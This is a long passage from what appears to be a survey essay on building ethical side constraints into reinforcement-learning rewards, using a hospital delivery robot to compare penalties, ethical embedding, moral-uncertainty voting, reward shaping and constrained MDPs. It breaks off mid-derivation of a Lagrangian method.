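Consequentialism is the view that acts should be judged by how good their outcomes are. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being. Many philosophers think side constraints are less different from consequentialism than they appear. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore argues that any plausible theory can be put in consequentialist form by treating whatever is relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to how good the outcome is. If breaking promises is wrong, for example, outcomes that contain a broken promise rank lower. An "outcome" here includes the act itself as well as what follows from it. For an absolute ban, James Dreier, whom Brown quotes, gives the forbidden act a "lexically prior negative weight", so that no amount of anything else can make up for it.

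In the mafia case, a ranking that everyone shares favours killing the sixth stranger, because five killings are worse than one, however bad each killing is. The rewriter therefore also has to make the ranking relative to the agent, so that the world in which you kill one person ranks lower for you than the world in which other people kill five.

In the hospital example, the recipe ranks taking the detour first, refusing second and going through the ward last. However, rewriting a constraint changes its form but not its content, so rewriting cannot recover a value that everyone forgot.

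Brown proves that a moral theory amounts to maximising a single shared ranking only if it meets three conditions. First, it must give every agent the same verdict on the same options. Second, it must always leave at least one option permissible. Third, if it forbids one option while permitting another, it must forbid the first in every other situation where both are available. Agent-relative rankings break the first condition. Brown objects that they give each agent something different to maximise, so no single thing is "the good".

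A rule that accepts anything good enough breaks the last condition. In Brown's example, an act is permissible if it yields at least 80% of the well-being of the best available act. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If the third option is worth 60 instead of 120, the cut-off drops to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes permissible alongside the one worth 100. No fixed ranking produces both results. A hospital could easily adopt a similar rule by accepting any route nearly as quiet as the quietest one available.

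Other critics complain that rewriting gets the reasons wrong. Howard argues that the rewritten theory forbids killing the sixth stranger because you should prefer to keep your own hands clean, when the real reason is the stranger's value as a person. Portmore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that this preference can itself come from the respect you owe the stranger. This seems a fair reply, though Portmore thereby concedes that the ranking itself needs explaining.

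S. A. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks that even if a theory can be rewritten this way, the more important question is whether anyone *should* do it. A reward designer has a practical motive much like that of Seth Lazar, who rewrites his own deontological theory so that he can apply the mathematics of decision-making under uncertainty to it. For that purpose, the rewritten theory only has to match the original's verdicts. The reasons behind those verdicts matter again when a case comes up that nobody ranked, because then there is no verdict to copy. Dreier's lexical weight is also not an ordinary number, so whether a single finite reward can replace it is a separate question.

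### Does maximising reward presuppose a moral theory?

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that reinforcement learning "smuggles in" a crude moral theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the pleasure it produces. In her account, a utilitarian and a trained agent both choose an act by its expected effect on a future total, and both rely on a simple signal, pleasure or reward, to stand for what is good. She concludes that AI safety problems such as reward hacking are old objections to utilitarianism in a new setting.

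The best answer comes from the literature on rewriting: very different moral views can be expressed as maximisation, including egoism and many lists of prohibitions. The hospital robot's reward counts deliveries and steps but nobody's pleasure, whereas a utilitarian would count every patient's. A designer can also reward acts themselves, whatever their consequences. Roff accepts that the design of the reward determines which values the system serves, so her label is too specific.

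A narrower version of the charge still holds. Training maximises a total, so enough of one thing can always outweigh a finite penalty for another. Anyone who believes in side constraints has reason to object to that, whatever goes into the reward. Roff suggests looking at constraints on what the system may do, of the kind philosophers have long used to block utilitarianism's worst conclusions.

### Character instead of rules or rewards

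In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) propose virtue ethics, the tradition that puts character first, as an alternative to both rules and a single reward. A virtue in a trained system would be a stable disposition of its policy, tested by whether it lasts when researchers reverse the system's incentives or change its partners. They argue that rules require someone to encode the principles in advance, and fail when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change. A single reward, they argue, combines many moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs and invites gaming.

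One method they favour, affinity-based reinforcement learning, starts from a template policy π₀ that behaves virtuously and penalises the system for departing from it:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda L$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, R is the return, L is the average squared difference between the policy's action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. Ghasemi and Crowley describe an earlier experiment in a simple role-playing game, in which raising λ moved the frequency of honest actions towards the template's.

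In the hospital example, if we ignore refusal, the template might take the ward route on 10% of trips. That route earns four points more than the detour, so the best policy takes it with probability 0.1 + 2/λ, up to a maximum of 1. A larger λ keeps the robot closer to the template, with 30% of trips through the ward at λ = 10 and 12% at λ = 100. But if building work adds four steps to the detour, a robot retrained under the new conditions at λ = 10 crosses the ward on half its trips. Its "character" has changed with its incentives, and a virtue is supposed to resist that kind of change.

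Ghasemi and Crowley offer a roadmap without experiments, and their concessions provide the best defence of the methods they criticise. Their proposed architecture begins with a "Deontic Guard", a hard filter for safety rules the system must never break, so they still rely on rules. They also ask whether all the ethical guidance will end up in a single reward anyway, and suggest that this may be a structural limit of standard reinforcement learning. Their point about brittle rules still has force. But someone must still choose the template or the people the system imitates, and if the template includes crossing wards at night, the robot will learn to do that too.

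### Where constraints come from

A hospital could take its constraints from the law, a nursing code or its staff's customs. Law is public and enforceable, but it often sets only a minimum, and a legal act can still be morally wrong. A nursing code may add duties of confidentiality and dignity, but it was written for people who already knew what those words meant. Staff customs cover much that neither the law nor the code mentions. Researchers who build systems around such norms usually stipulate a set and call behaviour moral if it complies. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that this criterion is clear but does not obviously capture morality.

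The hospital could also ask the people affected. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a common procedure in which researchers collect people's judgements on simulated dilemmas, such as those in the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars, infer a reward function for each person, and combine the results. But simulated dilemmas leave out the circumstances in which the system will work. Surveys can also miss people the system will affect, such as patients admitted after the survey ends.

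A moral theory covers more cases than any of these sources, because it can be applied to cases that nobody listed, but philosophers have not agreed on one. The sources also differ in form. A statute typically supplies a prohibition and a survey supplies degrees of preference, so combining them means converting a verdict about what is permitted into a score for how good something is, or the reverse.

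Published research often does not state which source of ethical constraints it chose. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work that appeared before January 2024. Their search returned 605 results, of which they kept 62 by one count in the paper and 48 by another. They sorted papers by the ethical approach that most influenced the algorithm.

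| Ethical approach | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Values of human experts | 13 |
| Deontological | 12 |
| Consequentialist | 11 |
| Virtue ethics | 4 |
| Other or unspecified | 5 |

Two papers each appear under two headings. The even split between rules and consequences is less informative than it seems, because most of the papers did not state their ethics explicitly. The reviewers had to infer it, and they used "consequentialist" as the default for papers that codified no rules or norms. The most common technique was changing the reward function, which 22 of the listed papers did.

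Vishwanath and colleagues also asked whose ethics each system followed. They list 14 papers in which a designer, user, expert or other person decides, and report that who decides is unspecified for most of the algorithms they reviewed. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) likewise criticizes several approaches because it is unclear how they obtained their moral values. This is a failure of reporting rather than of algorithms, and researchers could easily correct it.

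### When the sources conflict

Suppose fire regulations require the hospital to keep the quiet corridor clear, the nurses' code requires prompt medication, and the patients have asked for silence. The simplest way to resolve conflicts between these sources is a fixed ranking with the law on top. A ranking is easy to state and audit, but the highest-ranked source always prevails, even when far more is at stake for the others. A designer could instead treat each source as giving a reason that counts towards the verdict without settling it. This works better in cases such as breaking a dinner promise to save a drowning child, but someone has to weigh the reasons.

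In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) use voting to weigh moral theories against each other. They give each theory a credence, the degree of belief that it is correct, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory has a function that scores every action in every state. Adding up the scores, weighted by credence, would work if the theories shared a scale, but there may be no common unit for harm to people and breaches of duty, and a theory with larger scores would dominate. They therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of its scores.

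The example is a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit five people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track where it will hit two people, or push a large man in front of it, which stops it but harms him. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the deontological score counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad.

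In *variance voting*, each theory's vote for an action is the theory's score for that action minus its average score, divided by the standard deviation of its scores. The agent multiplies each vote by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. If we treat the case as a single decision with equal credences, the numbers are as follows.

| Action | Utilitarian score (vote) | Deontological score (vote) | Combined vote |
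|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 (0.98) | −4 (−1.37) | −0.20 |
| Switch tracks | −2 (0.39) | −1 (0.39) | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 (−1.37) | 0 (0.98) | −0.20 |

Switching wins although neither theory ranks it first, which is the kind of compromise Ecoffet and Lehman hoped for. Their other method, *Nash voting*, gives each theory an equal budget of votes and trains a separate agent to use it in that theory's interest. Each agent learns to put all its votes on the action its theory ranks first, so the top choice of the theory with even slightly more credence wins, and the compromise almost never does.

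Variance voting also has a flaw, because adding an option that no theory favors can change the choice between the others. In the ordinary trolley problem, with one person on the side track and five on the main one, an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism switches the trolley. Suppose the agent can also press a "doomsday" button that harms 300 people. Both theories rank this last by a wide margin, and the agent never does it. But the button's very low utilitarian score widens the spread of utilitarian scores, which shrinks the utilitarian vote between the other two actions, and the agent now does nothing. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that some such defect is unavoidable, since no deterministic voting system can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless a single theory dictates every result.

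A believer in side constraints would raise a more basic objection. The deontological theory in this example gives pushing the man a score of −4 instead of forbidding it, so the agent pushes him once credence in utilitarianism passes 75%. Voting also cannot supply a value that all the theories' scores omit. Ecoffet and Lehman leave the credences to the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people concerned, so someone must still decide whose views set them.

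Szabo and Modgil argue that even well-chosen credences should change with the circumstances. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. The insulin's value depends on how long the blockade lasts, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict that well. Szabo and Modgil therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when judging the option of saving the insulin, but not when judging the option of saving the patient, where the consequences are clear.

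This can make the robot reject an option that both theories favour. Suppose utilitarianism scores the insulin at 10 and the patient at 9, while a deontological theory scores them at 2 and 1. With equal credences in the two theories for the patient's room, that room's total is 5. If the utilitarian credence for the insulin room falls to 0.1, its total is only 2.8, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories score the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil regard such reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears when the groups are combined, and they do not think the result is necessarily a mistake. A designer could reasonably disagree, because the robot's doubt is about how long a blockade will last, and a wider margin of error on the utilitarian forecast would express that doubt without lowering the robot's credence in utilitarianism.

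## Adding ethical penalties to a single reward

The simplest way to bring an omitted value into a reward is to subtract something whenever the system harms it. The designer writes a second reward function for the ethical side of the task, multiplies it by a weight w and adds it to the task reward:

$$R(s,a)=R_{\text{task}}(s,a)+w\,R_{\text{ethics}}(s,a)$$

In the hospital, the ethical term could be −1 when the robot wakes the ward and 0 otherwise, so w is the size of the penalty. The ward route then returns 6 − w, and the detour still returns 2. The sum is an ordinary reward, so standard training methods work without modification. This probably helps explain why changing the reward was the most common technique in the research Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed.

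### A penalty is a price

A penalty above 4 sends the robot around the ward. That figure depends on the robot's best alternative, and the alternatives can change.

| Situation | Best alternative to the ward | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Detour open | Detour, returning 2 | 4 |
| Detour open, patients wake on half of trips | Detour, returning 2 | 8 |
| Detour closed | Refusing, returning 0 | 6 |
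| Detour closed, delivery worth 50 | Refusing, returning 0 | 46 |

While the detour is open, raising the value of a delivery from 10 to 50 doesn't change the robot's choice of route, because the reward for both routes rises by 40. A designer who tested the robot with a penalty of 5 would see it take the detour every time, whatever the delivery was worth. But if building work closed the quiet corridor one night, the same robot would cross the ward, because even a delivery worth 10 outweighs the penalty.

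A penalty therefore allows a violation when the reward is large enough, and it protects the patients only against the alternatives the designer foresaw. Sometimes the hospital wants this trade-off. With the detour closed, a penalty of 20 makes the robot refuse a routine delivery worth 10 but cross the ward with an urgent one worth 50, and many nurses would agree with both decisions. However, a finite penalty can imitate a side constraint only over the range of gains the designer considered.

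If the designer makes the penalty enormous, even a tiny risk of incurring it can stop the robot from making deliveries. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 and the detour carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of waking someone. The expected penalty is 10, which brings the detour's expected return to −8, so the robot never delivers anything. Training software can also shrink large penalties. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If a designer sets −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, clipping to between −1 and 1 reduces the collision penalty to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

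### The prices in published driving rewards

Every weighted penalty implies a trade-off between violations and other rewarded outcomes, whether or not its designer thought of it that way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out these trade-offs for research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten of the reward functions in detail. Nine of the ten papers left out part of the specification, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for it. Nine of the reward functions contained enough information to calculate the returns needed.

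"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone would rather the car stayed parked, but seven of the nine reward functions it tests score the crash higher. Knox gives a simple example of how this happens. If a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing, the trip that ends in a crash returns 3, while staying parked returns 0.

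To find the price of a crash, Knox and colleagues added a trip that succeeds. They then solved for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

For example, if success returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, then p is 5/6. Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. The reward in Isele and colleagues (2018) gives 1 for getting through an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. If we ignore the small time penalty, ten successful crossings offset one collision.

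Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could break even while crashing about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

These rewards were for research, one of them for a racing video game, so the figures do not describe cars on the road. Another argument for low penalties is practical: a system that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start low and rise to its true value during training. This seems right, because only the final reward needs to express what people would accept.

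The low penalties probably result largely from how people choose weights. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained system behaved acceptably. Knox also reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. Trial and error tests a penalty only against the alternatives present in training, so it would not show what the hospital robot does when the detour closes. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, still describe the design of driving rewards as neglected, with safety long treated only as a penalty for collisions.

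By the same calculation, if the hospital detour is closed and the penalty is 100, crossing the ward has a higher expected reward than refusing as long as the chance of waking anyone is below 6%. A nurse who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can say whether a 6% chance is acceptable, but would struggle to say whether 100 is the right weight.

Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so that it needs no separate weights. Governments already price small risks of death this way. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Using money makes the prices public and consistent, which is better than leaving them hidden. But it will not satisfy anyone who objects to pricing an ethical value at all, and someone must still list what belongs in the sum. A driving reward that omits passengers' comfort will produce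 harsh braking even if it is expressed in money.

### Computing a penalty that is large enough

If the designer knows the whole environment, a computer can find the smallest penalty that works. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) calls this ethical embedding. The method starts from three rewards. R₀ is the task reward. The normative reward R_N is zero or negative and punishes violations of a requirement. The evaluative reward R_E is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts. Each policy has three expected returns, V₀, V_N and V_E.

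A policy is *ethical* if it achieves both the highest possible V_N and the highest possible V_E. It is *ethical-optimal* if it has the highest V₀ among the ethical policies. This gives ethics lexical priority over the task. The problem is to find a weight w such that every policy that maximises the single reward R₀ + w(R_N + R_E) is ethical-optimal.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight always exists if at least one ethical policy exists. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, meaning those that always choose the same action in the same state. An unethical policy has a lower ethical return than an ethical one, so a large enough weight will make it lose. The designer can raise the weight until the last unethical policy has lost. If E stands for V_N + V_E and π* is an ethical-optimal policy, the condition is:

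$$w>\max_{\rho\ \text{unethical}}\frac{V_0(\rho)-V_0(\pi^*)}{E(\pi^*)-E(\rho)}$$

The numerator is what the robot gains on the task by behaving unethically, and the denominator is the ethical return it gives up. For the hospital ward, the ratio is (6 − 2)/1 = 4, as before. Checking every policy would take too long in a larger environment, so the algorithm computes and compares only the policies that are best for some value of w. These policies form part of the convex hull.

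Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw the garbage at another agent, push it aside harmlessly or take it to a bin. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, and every other step gives −1. Hitting the other agent adds a normative reward of −10, and using the bin adds an evaluative reward of 10. The discounted returns from the start are as follows.

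| Policy | V₀ | V_N | V_E | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Pushes it aside | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

They set the weight to 0.71, and an agent that trained on the combined reward learned to use the bin.

The result is an advance because it replaces trial and error with a calculation, but its guarantee depends on several assumptions. The ethical rewards must already be correct and complete, since Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately leave how to write them to others. The method does not protect a patient's privacy, for example, if neither ethical reward includes it. Training must also find an optimal policy, which it may not do with large neural networks.

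The assumption that an ethical policy exists can also fail. Suppose the hospital punishes the robot for waking patients but praises it for bringing water to a thirsty patient. If the robot cannot bring the water without waking someone, no policy achieves both the best V_N and the best V_E, and the theorem does not apply. The designer must again choose how much one value is worth in terms of the other. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) handles several values by ranking them. In its example of a self-driving car, different rankings of safety, comfort and progress produce different behaviour, so someone still has to choose the ranking.

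### What happens when the building changes

Dargasz (2025) independently tests ethical embedding in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Such tests are rare. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers usually compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics, and that the papers using the garbage game all came from one team. In Dargasz's simulation, an agent delivers a package across a river. If it collides with people on a narrow bridge, it might push them off, and other people might fall in and need rescue.

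The necessary weight was 0.53 when she considered only the agent's usual starting point, but 3.56 when she considered every possible state. The state that required the largest weight was one step from the delivery point, where the agent had to turn back to save someone. The hospital robot has a milder version of this problem. If it has already taken one step to the ward door, crossing returns 7 and going back to take the detour returns 1, so the penalty must exceed 6 instead of 4.

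With a weight of about 3.5, the trained agent delivered every package over 1,000 episodes, pushed nobody off the bridge and carried out all 874 necessary rescues. Dargasz's alternative, which follows explicit rules and ranks rescue above not pushing, pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes. The embedded agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. This is a good argument for weighing harms numerically, because a simple ranking of duties can miss a solution that satisfies all of them.

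The necessary weight depends on the map, which is a weakness of this method. When Dargasz had people fall into the water from a bridge instead of the shore, the necessary weight rose from 1.95 to 2.2, and the agent trained on the old map completed only 61 of 791 rescues on the new one. In another pair of maps, she moved a bystander from one bridge to the other. The necessary weight rose from 1.95 to 2.49, and the old agent pushed people off the bridge 195 times in 1,000 episodes. Much of this failure occurred because the neural network had learned only one map, which would cause trouble under any reward. But retraining with the old weight would not have been enough, because it was now too small in some states. Both times Dargasz had to recompute the weight and train a new agent, which again performed well.

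Because the algorithm is designed to find the smallest sufficient weight, it leaves little margin for such changes. A designer can add a margin, but the calculation cannot determine its size, which depends on buildings nobody has modelled yet.

### Paying for good deeds

Dargasz's embedded agent also learned where people were likely to fall in. It went there and waited for an accident instead of going to the delivery point. It did save the person who fell in, but it was rewarded for rescuing people and not for preventing accidents.

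A reward for good deeds can give an agent a reason to create the need for them. Suppose the hospital deducts 5 points from the robot's reward for waking a patient and adds 8 for settling a patient who is awake, which takes one extra step. Crossing the ward, waking someone and settling them returns 6 − 5 + 8 − 1 = 8, compared with 2 for the detour, so the bonus outweighs the penalty. The robot prefers the detour only if the bonus is below 2.

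Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep praise and blame in separate rewards partly so that an agent cannot collect praise while it ignores its duties. This helps when a norm forbids creating the problem that the agent is praised for fixing, but their definition of an ethical policy still requires as much praise as possible. Suppose a hospital robot receives a reward of 3 for picking up litter, and no norm mentions tipping over a bin. The robot can tip the bin in one step and pick up the litter in the next, gaining 1 each time after the deduction for two steps. Under this definition, the most ethical robot repeats this until the episode ends.

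The remedy is to make the penalty for making a mess equal to the reward for clearing it. Tipping the bin then gives a reward of −3 and picking up the litter gives +3, so the robot has wasted two steps. Litter that was already in the corridor is still worth clearing. In effect, the reward now measures how clean the corridor is when the robot finishes.

### Why shaping cannot add a constraint

Reward shaping looks similar but does something different. It adds extra rewards as hints to make learning faster, and careless hints can mislead. An agent that earns a reward for each move towards its goal, and loses nothing for moving away, may go in circles forever. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and the agent receives the change in potential at each step:

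$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Going in a circle now gains nothing, because the agent ends at the potential where it began. Over a whole episode, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the final state is 0 by convention, so the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy from a given starting state, so the shaping does not change which policy is best.

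For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot add a constraint. Suppose the designer sets the potential to −5 while a patient is awake and 0 otherwise. The robot loses 5 when it wakes the ward, but gets the 5 back when the episode ends and the potential goes back to 0. The ward route still has a return of 6. The litter scheme works because it does not give the penalty back at the end of the episode, so the best policy can change.

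The hint may still influence a partly trained robot, so the patients could seem safe early on and lose their protection as training continues. An ethical term therefore needs to change which policy is best, which potential-based shaping cannot do. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the word "shaping" for a term based on records of human behaviour, meant to make agents help injured people or avoid hitting animals. Their method also has to change the best policy to have a lasting effect, even though it is called shaping.

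Researchers often blur this distinction. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving publications included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. They studied eight of these closely, and none explicitly separated the hints from the true reward or showed that the hints left the best policy unchanged. When the two are mixed, a reader cannot tell whether a penalty for changing lanes expresses a value or a guess about how to drive well.

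### Harm that would happen anyway

A penalty for a bad outcome doesn't change which action an agent learns to take if the outcome will happen whatever the agent does. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, gives the example of Albert, who can camp at a safe spot for a reward of 10 or at an easier, unsafe one for 20. Camping at the unsafe spot will burn down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100, but a pyromaniac will burn it down in any case. Safe camping therefore returns −90 and unsafe camping −80, so training teaches Albert to camp unsafely. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only changes the returns to −990 and −980.

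Herlau's solution is to penalise Albert only for harm he causes. The method uses a causal diagram supplied by the designer. It tests whether unsafe camping caused the fire by supposing that the pyromaniac had stayed away. In that case the fire depends on where Albert camps, so unsafe camping counts as a cause. Because the fire would come eventually whatever Albert did, the method measures blame by how much his action shortened the expected time until it. Unsafe camping now returns 20 − 100 = −80, while safe camping returns 10. In Herlau's experiments, the agent learned to camp safely.

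Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to minimise harm or to avoid causing it. If a fire drill is about to wake the whole ward, a hospital that only wants to minimise lost sleep has little reason to send its robot the long way round, but a hospital that thinks its robot should never be the one to wake patients still does. An ordinary penalty on the outcome cannot express that second view. Herlau's method can, but it moves part of the risk of omission to the diagram, because it assigns the robot no blame for a harm that the diagram leaves out.

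### Can one number express any goal?

These difficulties might come from poorly chosen rewards, or any single-number reward might have them. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number is insufficient and creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They favour a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective.

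*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew et al., 2024) recommends a vector reward where values or stakeholders conflict. Ghasemi and Crowley add that a vector lets designers look at the available trade-offs and select a policy that meets a minimum on every value. But a robot can follow only one policy at a time, so there must eventually be a rule for choosing one based on the vector. If that rule is a weighted sum, a single reward with the same weights would lead to the same choice.

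Other rules for combining objectives can select options that no weighted sum would. Suppose a fast route scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, a quiet route scores 0 for speed and 10 for quiet, and a middle route scores 4 for each. A hospital that requires at least 4 for each every night would choose the middle route. If speed has a weight of 1 and quiet has a weight of w, the middle route scores 4 + 4w. It beats the fast route only if w is above 1.5, and the quiet route only if w is below about 0.67, so no weight selects it. Alternating between the fast and quiet routes would average 5 for each objective, but every other night would be noisy.

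The reward hypothesis in Sutton and Barto's textbook, that a single reward can express any goal, is more relevant to ethical constraints than the claim by Silver and colleagues, which is mainly about how intelligence arises. David Abel and colleagues tested a version of the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They asked whether a reward that depends only on the current step can single out a given set of acceptable policies, or reproduce a given ranking of policies or of sequences of events. For each kind of task, they found cases where no such reward exists.

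Equal treatment is a simple case. Suppose the robot visits ward A and then ward B, and can be quick or gentle in each. The hospital accepts quick visits to both or gentle visits to both, but not one of each. If the reward for each visit depends only on the ward and how the robot treats it, the two equal treatments have the same combined return as the two unequal ones, because both totals contain the same four rewards. Such a reward therefore cannot favour both forms of equal treatment over the unequal ones, and if both equal treatments earn the maximum return, both unequal ones must earn it too.

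In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between them. They show that a reward can express the goal if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | A view that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are ranked or tied | Justice and mercy cannot be compared |
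| Transitivity | The ranking has no cycles | The ward beats the detour, which beats refusing, which beats the ward |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into two others keeps their order | If one of two equally deserving wards must bear the noise, tossing a coin is better than simply choosing one |
| Continuity | Between a better and a worse prospect, some gamble is exactly as good as a middle one | No chance of waking a patient is worth a delivery |
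| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event may shrink the difference between two later histories by a set factor, but otherwise leaves it alone | Waking a patient is worse after promising them quiet |

The first four axioms already imply that every complete history has a numerical value, and the reward at each step can be the change in that value. This reward may depend on the whole history so far. With the fifth axiom, the reward can depend on the latest observation and action alone, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step.

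Adding memory to the state can therefore repair a breach of the fifth axiom. If the state records whether the robot promised a patient quiet, the reward can subtract more for waking that patient after a promise. Memory can also help enforce equal treatment. If the state records how the robot behaved on ward A, the reward can subtract 1 when it behaves differently on ward B. Logical rules can generate these records automatically, but the designer still has to know which facts to record, because a record of everything would be too large to learn from.

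Memory does not help with lexical priority, which breaks the continuity axiom. If patients' sleep has priority over deliveries, the detour ranks first, refusing second and waking the ward last. Continuity requires some gamble between the detour and waking the ward to be exactly as good as refusing. No gamble meets this requirement, because one with any chance of waking the ward, however small, is worse than refusing, and one with no such chance is just the detour, which is better than refusing.

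A finite penalty always leaves a break-even chance of waking patients, at which a gamble between the detour and the ward is as good as refusing. That chance is 1 in 48 with a penalty of 100 and 1 in 498 with a penalty of 1,000. It shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a similar conclusion in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023). They show that a single reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of its objectives, which excludes lexical priority and most other rules for combining objectives. They also examine "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as never entering a place it could not leave. The agent may be able to leave a storeroom in one building but not in another,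 so no fixed reward for entering storerooms can express this rule in every building.

These results are compatible with the ethical embedding theorem, which shows that a finite penalty can produce lexical priority. The theorem covers only the best policy in a single known environment, where no unethical policy comes arbitrarily close to being ethical. Bowling and colleagues require the reward to rank every possible gamble correctly, including ones that no current environment contains. The hospital's penalty of 5, for example, is enough to enforce its priorities only while the detour is open.

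The failure of continuity is also a reason to doubt lexical priority. Suppose a squeaky door on the detour wakes a patient on one trip in a thousand. If sleep has strict priority, the robot must refuse every delivery, and the embedding method will set a penalty above 2,000 to ensure that it does. Dargasz noticed a similar rigidity when a person in the water needed help but was in no danger of drowning. Her agents went straight to the rescue, although a slightly longer route would have let them deliver the package on the way. Most hospitals would probably tolerate the squeaky door but not a robot that goes through the ward every night, and they might find it easier to state the rate of waking they will accept than to find a penalty that produces it.

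## Setting limits on violations instead of prices

If a hospital can state how often it will let its robot wake patients, the designer can use that rate directly. The task reward stays as it is, a separate count records violations as a cost, and a limit applies to the cost. Researchers call an MDP with such a limit a constrained MDP. Its solution is the policy π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

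where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of an episode, and d is the limit. A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit, without converting them into a common unit.

Suppose each delivery job is an episode, and the cost is 1 if the robot wakes the ward and 0 otherwise. With d = 0.5, the robot is allowed to wake the ward on at most half its jobs on average. The ward route returns 6 and the detour 2, so the robot does best by taking the ward route on every second job, for an average return of 4.

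Unlike a penalty, the limit caps violations at the same level when circumstances change. If the detour closes, a robot retrained with the same limit delivers on half of its jobs and refuses the rest, whether a delivery is worth 10 or 50.

However, training will use up whatever the limit allows. The detour with the squeaky door wakes a patient on one trip in a thousand. A cautious hospital might set the limit at one job in a hundred to leave room for accidents. The best policy then deliberately goes through the ward on about nine jobs in a thousand, because each crossing gains four points and the limit still allows it. The limit applies equally to wakings caused by accidents and by shortcuts.

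### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve a constrained MDP turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets training find the size. It uses a function called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The number λ, which cannot be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per violation. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average cost Ĉ and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

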